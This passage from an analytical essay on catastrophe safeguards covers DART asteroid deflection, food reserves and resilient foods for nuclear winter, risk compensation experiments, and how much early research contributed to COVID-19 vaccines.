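That confidence comes from a test on one asteroid, Dimorphos, which is a rubble pile. β depends on the target's strength and structure, and an asteroid of solid rock or metal might throw off much less debris. In The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026), Hera's mission scientist Michael Kueppers says scientists need to investigate what the impact did to Dimorphos before they can apply the technique to another asteroid.

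The DART test raised the chance of stopping an asteroid due in 2045, because engineers building a deflector can now start with a design that worked and a rough idea of how hard it pushes. It did not help stop one due next year, because the spacecraft destroyed itself in the test and, as Nancy Chabot said in February 2026, NASA did not have another ready.

How much that chance rose depends on how quickly they can build another. NASA began funding DART in 2015 and hit Dimorphos seven years later. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 eight years before it might have struck Earth, so a mission on DART's schedule would have reached it about a year before then. A copy should take less time than the original, but a dangerous asteroid may be poorly known and hard to reach. DART's engineers could choose an asteroid that astronomers had studied since 1996, and a date when it would be unusually close to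 Earth. Even with those advantages, the team missed its first launch window because the camera needed strengthening and the solar panels were late.

### Plans for a faster response

Most current plans are to reach an asteroid quickly and observe it. In 2022 a National Academies survey of planetary science recommended that NASA follow DART and the NEO Surveyor telescope with a rapid flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 metres across, but no such mission has flown. A flyby would show how large a threatening asteroid is and what a deflector would have to move.

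ESA and the Japanese space agency are developing another spacecraft, Ramses, to study Apophis when it passes about 32,000 kilometres above Earth on 13 April 2029. Apophis will miss Earth, but Ramses has to be there on time, so the project gives some practice in building a spacecraft to a fixed deadline. In February, The Washington Times reported that China's deflection test had a target launch date of 2027. None of these projects would leave a finished deflector in storage.

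Deciding to fund a spacecraft may take longer than building it. Michigan Public (2024) describes an exercise in which American officials faced an imaginary asteroid that telescopes could not see again for more than six months. They could wait, send a spacecraft to fly past it, or start work on a more expensive one that could stay with the asteroid and perhaps push it. Payload, a trade publication, reports that participants in one such exercise expected trouble marshalling the resources to respond. DART could not test whether a government would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a danger that the next observation might rule out.

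### From millimetres per second to an Earth radius

A change of 2.7 millimetres per second is roughly a snail's pace, but its effect builds up. For a push along the direction of travel, the displacement after time t is roughly

displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t

If an asteroid in a nearly circular orbit speeds up by 1 percent, each orbit takes about 3 percent longer. The orbit becomes about 2 percent wider, and the time it takes grows as the width to the power of 3/2. The asteroid therefore falls further behind its old schedule with every orbit. Slowing it down has the opposite effect.

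Dimorphos is a good check on this rule. It moved around Didymos at about 17.4 centimetres per second, and DART slowed it by 2.7 millimetres per second, or 1.55 percent. Three times that is 4.65 percent, which is 33 minutes of its original orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes.

If an asteroid of the same size and mass were orbiting the Sun alone and heading for the centre of the Earth, a DART-like impact would move it about 2,600 kilometres in ten years. To miss, it would have to move at least one Earth radius, 6,371 kilometres, which would take about 25 years. This estimate assumes that the push is along the asteroid's path and that no planet bends its orbit. It also ignores Earth's gravity, which pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. With gravity included, an asteroid approaching at 10 kilometres per second would have to move about 50% farther, which would take 37 years.

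The next table applies the same push to other asteroids, assuming the same density and β. It also includes the real pair, Didymos and its moon. The pair's speed around the Sun changed by only 11.7 millionths of a metre per second because Didymos is much heavier than its moon.

| Target | Change in speed | Displacement in 10 years | Time to move one Earth radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone asteroid, 60 m | 43 mm/s | 41,000 km | 1.6 years |
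| Lone asteroid, 151 m | 2.7 mm/s | 2,600 km | 25 years |
| Didymos and Dimorphos together | 0.0117 mm/s | 11 km | 5,800 years |
| Lone asteroid, 1 km | 0.0093 mm/s | 9 km | 7,200 years |
| Lone asteroid, 10 km | 0.0000093 mm/s | 9 m | 7.2 million years |

The 60-metre row, for an asteroid about the size of 2024 YR4, is too optimistic. The factor of three builds up over whole orbits and is closer to one over a shorter time, so the real wait could be nearly five years. Such a hard blow might also break the asteroid apart instead of moving it.

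Deflecting a 151-metre asteroid with a single DART requires decades of warning, and doing it in ten years would require several spacecraft. Amy Mainzer, an astronomer who leads planetary defence missions for NASA, told Busiek that people need "years, or ideally decades" before a close approach. Doubling the warning time doubles the asteroid's displacement, so finding it earlier can help as much as using a bigger spacecraft.

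### Asteroids large enough to cause extinction

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across, 66 times as wide as Dimorphos. At the same density, an asteroid that size would be about 290,000 times as massive, so DART would move it nine metres in a decade. Even with a century of warning, it would take some 72,000 DARTs to shift it by one Earth radius. Larger rockets would reduce that number, but a 50-tonne spacecraft at the same speed would carry 86 times DART's momentum, so the same shift would still take more than 800 of them.

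A gentler force would not work either. Engineers have proposed a "gravity tractor", a heavy spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and tows it by gravity alone. Over ten years, a 20-tonne tractor 7.5 kilometres from the centre of a 10-kilometre asteroid would change its speed by about 0.0075 millimetres per second. With a century of warning, the necessary change is 0.67 millimetres per second.

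The remaining option is a nuclear explosive, which in the usual proposal goes off some distance from the asteroid. Its X-rays vaporise a thin layer of the surface. The vapour shoots outward and the asteroid recoils, much as Dimorphos recoiled from its debris. A 2010 National Academies report, *Defending Planet Earth*, concluded that nuclear explosions were the only practical means then available against objects more than a kilometre across.

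Nuclear deflection is at a much earlier stage than kinetic impact. In 2024 Nathan Moore and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories fired an X-ray pulse at pieces of silica about a centimetre wide and measured how fast the resulting vapour pushed them away. They calculated that the method could deflect asteroids up to about 4 kilometres across. Nobody has tried it in space, where a 1963 treaty forbids nuclear explosions.

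We therefore learned little from DART about how to stop an asteroid that could end humanity. Its software for hitting a small target would be of some use, as would the finding that escaping material can supply much of the push, but the spacecraft would be far too weak. The danger is also already very small. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in the next century at less than one in 150 million, because astronomers have found nearly all of them. Comets aside, even a perfect deflector for asteroids of that size could lower the risk of extinction by no more than that. The test did much more to reduce the risk of losing a city or a region.

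### Could someone aim an asteroid at Earth?

In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* that deflection technology might be more dangerous than asteroids. Anyone able to turn a dangerous asteroid away from Earth could, in principle, turn a harmless one towards it, and many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it. Large impacts are so rare that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the protection. They supported continuing the search for asteroids, but thought governments should not build deflectors until astronomers found a threatening asteroid.

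DART itself posed no such danger, and the worry is about what comes after a successful prototype. *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022), a study from before the impact, reported that the change to the two asteroids' solar orbit would be too small to put them on course for Earth. NASA says the same of the actual result.

One reply is that hitting Earth takes much better aim than missing it. A defender can push an asteroid harder than necessary without doing harm, but an attacker would have to get the push almost exactly right. Suppose an asteroid would miss Earth by a million kilometres and the attacker knows β to within 9 percent, about as well as Song and colleagues know it for Dimorphos. The error in the displacement is then about 90,000 kilometres, and the chance of landing within one Earth radius of the target is about 6 percent at best. But an attacker could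 correct the course with further pushes, or wait for an asteroid that would pass much closer. Better measurements of β, which Hera is meant to provide, would help attackers as well as defenders.

An asteroid would also make a poor weapon. The attack would take years, astronomers would probably see the orbit change, and other countries could try to push the asteroid back. Any government capable of this could do the same damage sooner with nuclear missiles. That is reassuring about ordinary military rivalry, but less so about a leader or group that wants to kill everyone, since nuclear missiles might not do that and an asteroid 10 kilometres across could.

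Deflections that only partly succeed pose a more ordinary problem. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart pointed out in 2004 that pushing an asteroid moves its expected point of impact across the Earth's surface before moving it off the planet. If the push fails halfway, the asteroid hits people who were not originally in danger. The 2,600 kilometres of deflection that one DART might achieve in ten years could move the impact from one country to another. Governments would need to agree beforehand on who decides and who pays for the damage.

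How seriously to take Sagan and Ostro's objection depends on the size of the asteroid. For the largest ones, Ord considers it extremely unlikely that humans would cause an impact, deliberately or by accident, but thinks this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact. Astronomers would probably see such an asteroid coming decades ahead, so governments lose little by limiting work on nuclear deflection to calculations and laboratory tests until they need more. For asteroids the size of Dimorphos, the greater danger is finding one on its way too late to build a deflector. Thousands of them are still undiscovered, the warning could be short, and a spacecraft like DART cannot move anything large enough to threaten humanity.

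## Capabilities kept in reserve

A standby capability, such as a finished spacecraft stored beside a rocket, protects people only if it meets four conditions when the danger comes:

1. It exists, in working form and in sufficient quantity.
2. Somebody has maintained it.
3. Somebody has the authority to order its use, and will.
4. It works fast enough.

Suppose each of the four conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the reserve would still be more likely to fail than to work.

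The probabilities have to be the ones that apply during the catastrophe. A government that would almost certainly open its grain stores in a drought may be unable to do so after a nuclear war has destroyed its capital and cut its roads.

Governments easily neglect maintenance because nothing visible happens when they stop paying for it. In 2006 California began buying ventilators, masks and three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, for more than $200 million. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2020 that the state had stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save a few million dollars a year, and that it no longer had the hospitals when the coronavirus arrived.

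Stored equipment can also break without anyone noticing. If it fails at a rate of 10 percent a year and inspectors restore it to working order every T years, the probability that it works at a random moment is (1 − e^(−0.1T)) / (0.1T). That probability is 95 percent with yearly inspections and 63 percent with inspections every ten years.

### Protection from weapons nobody fires

Stored food protects people only when they eat it, so a secret grain store would feed them as well as a public one. A nuclear deterrent is supposed to protect a country because other governments expect the country to use it. A secret arsenal would therefore deter nobody, while convincing fakes might deter attacks for years.

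A deterrent can therefore work even if it is unreliable. A government planning an attack compares what it would gain with the harm retaliation would do, multiplied by how likely it thinks retaliation is. If the attack would gain it 1 unit and retaliation would do 100 units of harm, the attack is not worthwhile once the government thinks retaliation is more than 1 percent likely. If the attacker makes this calculation, a 41 percent chance of working is ample for a deterrent, though it would be poor for a food reserve.

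A deterrent is a deployed safeguard even while the missiles stay in their silos, because it influences other governments every day. Food in a warehouse is on standby, so someone who counts only deployed safeguards should include the missiles but not the food.

But missiles on alert, unlike food, carry the danger of a launch in response to a false alarm. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites American records from 1977 to 1983, when warnings of a possible missile threat led to between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year. In some years, two went on to a higher level. Any of these conferences could in principle have ended in a mistaken launch.

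Deterrence lowers the risk of nuclear war only if it prevents more such wars than it causes by accident. It may also prevent large conventional wars, but an accidental nuclear war could do far more damage. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to show whether deterrence lowers the risk. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

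### Food without sunlight

A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid could put enough smoke or dust into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years, though scientists dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. Denkenberger works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies "resilient foods", which people could produce with little or no sunlight. These foods include seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. ALLFED also studies ways to grow ordinary crops in a colder world, such as moving them to the tropics.

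The obvious alternative is to store food. Denkenberger and colleagues object that five to ten years' supply for everyone would be very expensive, and that buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime. Preparing to produce food can take several forms, and they leave very different things in place:

| Preparation | What exists before the catastrophe | What is still missing |
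|---|---|---|
| Research | Estimates of which foods people could produce, how fast and at what price | Experience of producing them |
| Written plan | Chosen sites, priorities and people responsible | Food and equipment |
| Pilot factory | A working process, trained staff and a list of problems to fix | Enough output to feed a city |
| Stockpile | Food that people can eat the same day | Anything to eat once it runs out |
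| Production capacity | Factories or farms that can keep producing | Guaranteed power, raw materials and transport |

Research is theoretical work and a pilot factory is a prototype. Only stockpiles and production capacity are standby capabilities, but a written plan can speed up everything else.

García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, calculate how fast the world could scale up production of protein from bacteria, starting from almost nothing. The bacteria grow in a tank on methane, oxygen and ammonia, and the factory dries them into a powder that is 50 to 80 percent protein. A plant making about 100,000 tonnes a year would normally take 87 weeks to build and cost $329 million. Crews working around the clock could finish it in 27 weeks for $481 million.

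The team assumes that builders could redirect the $489 billion a year that the chemical, power, paper and similar industries invest. That would pay for about a thousand plants a year, and supplying all the world's protein would take 2,400 to 3,900. On these assumptions, the plants would meet 7 to 11 percent of the world's protein needs after one year and 100 percent after 2.5 to 4.5 years.

Food stocks would last only three to six months. Methane protein factories built after the catastrophe would therefore come years too late to meet the fourth condition, even though the calculation assumes international cooperation that García Martínez and colleagues call unprecedented. If equipment and skilled workers were no obstacle, they think building the factories could take little more than a year, which is still too long. The bacteria also contain enough nucleic acid to cause gout and kidney stones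 in people who eat a lot of them, so the factories would need an extra processing step.

Other foods would have to fill the gap. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) propose that people first eat stored grain and the livestock they can no longer feed. As these stocks run out, people would rely mainly on potatoes, seaweed and sugar made from plant fibre. The seaweed and sugar could be produced in large quantities after about six months. Greenhouse crops, grain grown in new locations and protein from bacteria would follow some months later. The proposed diets would avoid life-threatening deficiencies if governments had prepared and the response worked.

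Food stocks leave little time to start new production. If production begins D months after the catastrophe and then rises steadily until it feeds everyone ten months later, the world uses D months' worth of stored food before production begins and another five months' worth while it grows. Six months of stocks are enough only if production begins within a month. Three months of stocks are not enough even if it begins immediately, unless rationing and slaughtered livestock make up the difference. Each month sooner that a plan gets production started saves a month of food for the whole world.

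Factories that already exist would help most. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that each full-sized plant could meet the minimum protein needs of up to 2.6 million people. Building 3,000 in advance and leaving them idle would cost about a trillion dollars. A cheaper first step is to plan how companies that make animal feed from methane could convert their plants to human food. These companies would maintain the plants and train the staff for their own reasons, which would meet the second condition. However, they would probably build far fewer than 3,000 plants.

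### What $100 million of preparation might buy

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate how much about $100 million of planning, research and development would improve humanity's long-term prospects. For nuclear war, the core of their model is a multiplication:

benefit = p × T × L × m × (1 − c)

Here p is the yearly probability of a full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and T is the number of years before the preparations go out of date. L is the share of humanity's long-term potential that such a war would destroy, m is the share of that loss the preparations would avert, and c is the share of the benefit lost to risk compensation. The paper has two versions, one based partly on a survey and the other on the judgement of co-author Anders Sandberg.

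| Input (average) | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of war, p | 0.6%, from an analysis of false alarms | 0.5%, from the years without nuclear war |
| Useful life of preparations, T | 20 years, from an earlier paper | 75 years, from how slowly industry replaces equipment |
| Loss of potential, L | 42%, from the survey | 7%, his judgement |
| Share averted, m | 30%, from the survey | 20%, his judgement |
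| Risk compensation, c | 4%, the authors' judgement | 0.4%, his judgement |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Benefit from these averages | 1.5% of long-term potential | 0.5% of long-term potential |

The benefit is a gain in long-term potential, which is not quite the same as a lower probability of extinction. A 42 percent loss of potential could mean a 42 percent chance of losing everything, or it could mean that humanity is certain to survive, but in a permanently worse world.

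The war probability is the best-supported estimate in the survey version. An earlier analysis of how a false alarm could lead to war gave a range of estimates that averages about 2 percent a year. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered this average to just under 0.8 percent to account for the 47 years since 1975 without such a war. Assuming further years without war lowers it to 0.6 percent. They left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so the true figure could be higher.

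L and m rest on much less evidence. The team sent its survey to 32 researchers and eight replied. Two of them had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. The survey asked for a single estimate of the percentage of long-term harm that an extra $100 million would avert. To answer well, a respondent would have to judge whether the foods would work, someone would keep the plans up to date, governments would act on them and the food would arrive in time. If respondents skipped any of those judgements, their answers were probably too high.

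The paper draws each input 32,000 times at random from a range, instead of multiplying averages. It also includes smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10 percent. These shocks contribute about as much to the result as nuclear war in the survey version, but about a hundredth as much in Sandberg's.

The team then compared resilient foods with AI safety research, which many people concerned with existential risk consider the top priority. On average, the team assumes that about 500 researchers will work on AI safety, each costing $6 million over a career, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3 percent of AI catastrophes. Plausible values for that last figure run from 0.1 to 10 percent, so the AI safety estimate is itself very uncertain.

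In the survey version, the next dollar spent on resilient foods has a 98 percent chance of doing more good than an extra dollar spent on AI safety, and the hundred-millionth dollar has an 84 percent chance. Sandberg's version gives 99 and 93 percent. The next dollar has the higher chance because the model assumes that a dollar's value falls in proportion to the total already spent, and ALLFED and its volunteers had spent the equivalent of less than $1 million.

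These percentages are the share of random draws in which food is the better option, so they assume the model's structure is correct. If there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong, and a wrong model gives no information about which option is better, 98 percent becomes 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 50 = 74 percent. The paper says that uncertainty about the model and the theory behind it significantly reduces its authors' confidence.

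### Outside assessments

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Anca Hanea, who models risk, gave it 80 out of 100 but noted that the paper did not test other model structures. The political scientist Scott Janzwood, a former colleague of Sandberg's, gave it 65 and warned that policymakers might mistake the 84 percent figure for an experimental result.

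Bates (2023), a cost-effectiveness analyst and the most critical evaluator, gave the paper 40 in *Evaluation 1*. He agreed that fragile food supplies count as an existential risk but thought it premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this paper. He argued that comparing food only with AI safety could make a mediocre food programme look excellent if AI safety research were a poor investment. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, partly because companies might develop these foods anyway if they expected to sell them at a profit in a shortage.

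Bates also doubted that the first dollar is the most valuable. He pointed out that if the money buys an invention, spending is worth nothing until the invention is complete. He called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could avert about 40 percent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, because the estimate seemed to include nothing for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and it assumed that food distribution would survive.

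The paper reports that AI safety comes out ahead only if three important inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, take their pessimistic values at once. Bates replied that the authors had chosen those values. In the survey version, the pessimistic values include a yearly war probability of about 1 in 20,000 and a 3 percent share of harm averted. If the true value of even one input is outside the authors' range, the result might reverse.

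In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended the high value of early spending, arguing that some early research, such as finding out which foods could feed the most people, is cheap and makes success more likely. They also said they had meant to attract new money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety.

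Marie Buhl made a separate estimate in Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, which looks at a series of increasingly large pilot projects costing $10 million to $100 million. She gives the pilots a 15 to 60 percent chance of getting governments or philanthropists to adopt strong plans, and expects those plans, if adopted, to remove 5 to 30 percent of the existential risk from a nuclear winter. She describes both ranges as "just my intuition". Her estimate is easier to check against the four conditions than the survey's, which combined the chance of adoption with the effect of the plans.

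Middling values from her ranges are an 11 percent chance of a major nuclear war this century, a 0.5 percent chance that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe, a 30 percent chance that the pilots produce good plans, and a 12 percent reduction in risk if they do. Multiplying these gives a 0.002 percentage point reduction in existential risk. For a programme costing $32 million, that is about $160 million for each hundredth of a percentage point. Her own simulation gave about $260 million, with a 70 percent interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. She spent 15 to 20 hours on the whole project, had no background in the subject and placed only limited weight on the result.

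The authors' response to Bates puts the median benefit at 5 percentage points per billion dollars, or $2 million for each hundredth of a point. It also gives this median in another unit, but that figure implies a benefit four times as large. Buhl's estimate is about 130 times less favourable, mostly because the two estimates differ on how likely a nuclear war would be to ruin humanity's future permanently. She puts that probability at 0.12 to 2 percent, whereas the survey version puts it at 1 to 90 percent. Pilot factories cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the survivors of a nuclear war would recover.

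Pilots could at least show whether the food is practical. *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, by the charity research group CEARCH, estimates that developing one resilient food would cost about $23 million and cut famine deaths in a global shortfall by 0.66 percent. Developing four such foods would cost about as much as the programme in Denkenberger's survey and avert less than 3 percent of the deaths, while the survey's estimate for its programme was a 30 percent reduction in long-term harm. The gap is wide, though the two estimates measure different things. CEARCH's result depends heavily on whether evidence from a pilot would influence governments during a catastrophe.

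In a later report, *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, CEARCH concluded that the most promising approach was to lobby a few key governments to distribute food effectively, keep trading and adapt their farms. Such lobbying addresses the third condition, whether somebody will order the reserve's use. The report includes a reply that CEARCH undervalues research by equating it with pilots and field tests.

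### Would leaders take more risk?

A reserve could make leaders less afraid of the catastrophe it is meant for, and so less careful to avoid it. Because their caution would depend on how well they believe the reserve works, not on how well it really works, an unreliable reserve that everyone trusts is the most likely to do harm. Suppose a food reserve would halve the existential risk from nuclear war if it worked, and that leaders who take it for granted accept a 25 percent higher risk of war. If the reserve has a 41 percent chance of working, the existential risk becomes 1.25 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.41) = 0.99 of what it was, and the benefit almost disappears. With a 90 percent chance of working, the risk would fall to 0.69 of what it was.

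Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate this effect from the history of nuclear winter research. They reasoned that the theory raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Before the Cold War ended, arsenals shrank by about 20 percent, which they thought would reduce the damage from a war by about 10 percent. On these figures, a roughly 1,000 percent increase in expected harm led to a 10 percent reduction in actual harm, a hundredth as much. If leaders respond equally weakly to good news about food, larger arsenals would cancel about 1 percent of the reserve's benefit.

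That calculation credits nuclear winter research with all of the arms cuts, although the evidence that it caused any of them is poor. If the research caused none, the method implies no risk compensation. But the calculation counts only weapons, so it would not detect whether a leader who kept the same arsenal had become more willing to threaten war in a crisis.

*Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* argues that this is unlikely because a leader deciding whether to launch would give little thought to countries outside the war, where most of the people who need the food would live. It adds that food plans leave deterrence intact, since each side could still kill half of the other's population. On this argument, missile shields are more dangerous because they might let one side attack first and escape retaliation.

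The argument is weaker for a country that prepares only for its own survival. In the 1970s some American analysts took Soviet civil defence as a sign that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the shelters were not good enough to embolden those leaders to risk one. Better shelters might have done so, and the United States might have reacted differently to them.

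### Experiments on risk compensation

Researchers cannot randomly assign food reserves to nuclear powers, so the closest experiments concern solar geoengineering. This would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Critics worry that the prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

In 2016 Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz reported an experiment in which more than 650 people in Germany could give up money to offset carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about putting particles in the stratosphere offset more than those who had not, apparently because they found the idea threatening.

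Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo published a larger test in 2024, with 2,284 Americans. They compared people who read about solar geoengineering with people who read about climate change in general or an unrelated topic. They measured donations to climate charities from money the participants had earned, clicks on petitions, and support for a carbon tax. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and the data made a large effect unlikely.

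How geoengineering is described matters, though. In an American experiment published in 2019, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that people who read about it as a major solution worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. Presenting it as a partial solution did less to weaken that support.

Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) used a game in which a group had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to pay towards ordinary prevention. The others kept paying even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and often held back geoengineering that would have left everyone better off. Fear of risk compensation can therefore lead to deaths too, if it makes governments go without a useful reserve.

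Experiments with real protection have given mixed results. In a Munich study in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully than those without them and had about as many accidents. In the PROUD trial, published in 2015, English clinics gave a preventive drug to 544 men at high risk of HIV, about half of them immediately and the rest after a year. The men knew which group they were in. The immediate group had 86 percent fewer HIV infections, and other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups, so any extra risk-taking was too small to outweigh the benefit.

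Compensation is less likely with a food reserve than it was among Munich's taxi drivers, who gained time on every trip by driving faster and could feel the brakes working. Leaders get no such routine reward for risking nuclear war, and they would not see a food reserve work until it was too late to change course. The German result is less reassuring than it looks, because it seems to have come from fear of the technology, and few people would fear a food such as seaweed. The geoengineering experiments also all tested members of the public, and most used small sums of money or stated opinions, whereas nuclear policy depends on a few leaders under pressure from rivals and generals.

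The better the reserve, the more compensation it would take to cancel the benefit. If preparation averted 30 percent of the harm, as the survey respondents thought, the risk of war would have to rise by 43 percent. With middling values from Buhl's ranges, pilots reduce the risk by only 3.6 percent on average, so a general rise of just under 4 percent would be enough. If leaders became bolder only where the pilots had produced good plans, the rise needed would be about 14 percent. No experiment so far could detect a change that small in how leaders behave during a nuclear crisis.

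## From an existing remedy to actual protection

A safeguard can be in use and still fail to reach most of the people who need it. By 8 December 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial, 69 percent of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with fewer than 4 percent in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). The research and prototypes were the same for everyone, so COVID-19 vaccines are a good case for separating the contribution of early research from that of wide use.

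### A design borrowed from MERS

Coronaviruses use a spike-shaped protein on their surface to get into cells, and the protein changes shape in the process. A vaccine should show the immune system the earlier shape, because antibodies have to recognise that shape to stop a virus before it infects a cell. But the protein is unstable and tends to flip into the later shape on its own.

Researchers solved this problem while working on MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. Jesper Pallesen and colleagues replaced two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a stiff amino acid that keeps a bent part of the protein from straightening. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a 2019 review, reports that the stabilised spike produced broader and stronger virus-blocking antibodies than the natural one.

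The stabilised spike design has still not protected anyone from MERS, which kills more than 30 percent of known patients. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, published in February 2026, reports that nobody has yet developed a safe and effective vaccine against the disease. The paper's candidate fully protected alpacas but is at most ready for human trials. In 2019, anyone judging the stabilised spike by how many people it had protected would have rated it at zero.

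The genome of the new coronavirus became public on 11 January 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, with the same two prolines in the new virus's spike. The remaining steps took much longer:

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Genome to first trial dose | 11 January to 16 March | 65 |
| First trial dose to start of large trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
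| Start of large trials to first results | 27 July to 9 November | 105 |
| First results to Britain's first public dose | 9 November to 8 December | 29 |

Moderna's vaccine was the first given in a trial, but the first results came from Pfizer and BioNTech, whose large trial began on the same day as Moderna's. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and the United States followed on 11 December.

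Vaccine design took two of the 332 days, so faster design could have saved hardly any of them. Most of the time went to testing whether the vaccines were safe and effective, while the companies learned to make them in bulk.

The time saved by the MERS research is harder to estimate. Oxford University and AstraZeneca used the spike without the two prolines, and British clinics began giving their vaccine on 4 January 2021, 27 days after Pfizer's. On 31 December 2020, China approved a vaccine from Sinopharm, which used the much older method of killing whole viruses. The world would probably still have had a vaccine by early 2021 without the stabilised spike.

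Without the stabilised spike, the world might have had a weaker vaccine and fewer doses. The first large trials found about 95 percent protection against illness for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and about 70 percent for AstraZeneca's, although the trials differed and the prolines that stabilise the spike may explain little of the gap. In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimate that Pfizer and Moderna supplied about 4.5 billion of the 13.6 billion doses people received. The Oxford team behind AstraZeneca's vaccine had also tried its method on MERS first, so MERS research as a whole contributed more than the stabilised spike did.

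### How many lives did vaccination save?

Any estimate of the lives vaccines saved in 2021 depends on how many people would have died without them. Watson and colleagues, at Imperial College London, modeled the spread of the virus in 185 countries, excluding China. For each country, they estimated how many people an average case would have infected at each point in the pandemic if nobody had been immune. They then simulated the pandemic with the same rates of spread but no vaccines, and compared deaths with and without vaccines.

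Fitting the model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths gave an estimate of 14.4 million lives saved by the first year of vaccination. Many countries miss a large share of such deaths, so the model was also fitted to excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. That gave an estimate of 19.8 million lives saved, or 63 percent of the 31.4 million people who would have died without vaccination.

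In 2025 Ioannidis and colleagues published a far lower estimate of 2.5 million lives, even though they counted nearly three more years, up to October 2024. They did not model the spread of the virus. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of infections that kill × effectiveness against death

Ioannidis and colleagues assume that, among people over 70 who lived at home and had a vaccine in 2021 before ever catching the virus, 20 percent would have caught it by November, 1.8 percent of those would have died, and the vaccines prevented 75 percent of the deaths. For a million such people, that means the vaccines saved 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 = 2,700 lives.

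The two estimates are further apart than they look because they cover different periods. In the lower estimate, only about 1.1 million of the 2.5 million lives were saved before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, roughly the period Watson and colleagues studied. Their estimate from reported deaths for that period is about 13 times as high.

Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that such complex models are unreliable, and that Watson's team assumed infections were deadlier and vaccines more effective than they were. The team's assumption about how countries would have behaved without vaccines probably matters at least as much. Watson and colleagues kept the spread of the virus as it really was, so countries without vaccines still reopen on the same dates in 2021, though many reopened only because they had vaccines. They acknowledge this but made no adjustment, since nobody can say what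 governments would have done instead. The ozone simulation in which people ignore rising skin cancer for decades has the same weakness.

The protection that vaccination gives to other people explains much less of the gap. Ioannidis and colleagues left it out because they judged that vaccines did little to prevent infection for long, but even Watson's team, who counted it, attribute 79 percent of the lives saved to direct protection of vaccinated people.

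There are also signs that 2.5 million is too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one study that found 1.6 million lives saved in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another that found 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Together these make 2.8 million, which is more than their total for the whole world, without counting the United States, India or China. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that more than 1.5 million lives were saved in 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which is more than Ioannidis and colleagues' worldwide figure for the same period. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes an estimate for 141 countries that lies between the two extremes.

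Vaccination very likely saved several million lives, but nobody knows whether the number was closer to 3 million or 15 million. This uncertainty remains even though the safeguard was deployed to billions of people and researchers tracked the disease daily. Estimates of how much a prototype contributes to preventing extinction are unlikely to be more precise.

### Arriving sooner or reaching more people

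COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20 percent of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization wanted 40 percent in every country. Watson and colleagues count 41 countries that missed the first target and 96 that missed the second. Richer countries had taken much of the supply, some manufacturers did not deliver the doses they had promised COVAX, and some doses arrived shortly before they expired. People in many countries were also reluctant to be vaccinated.

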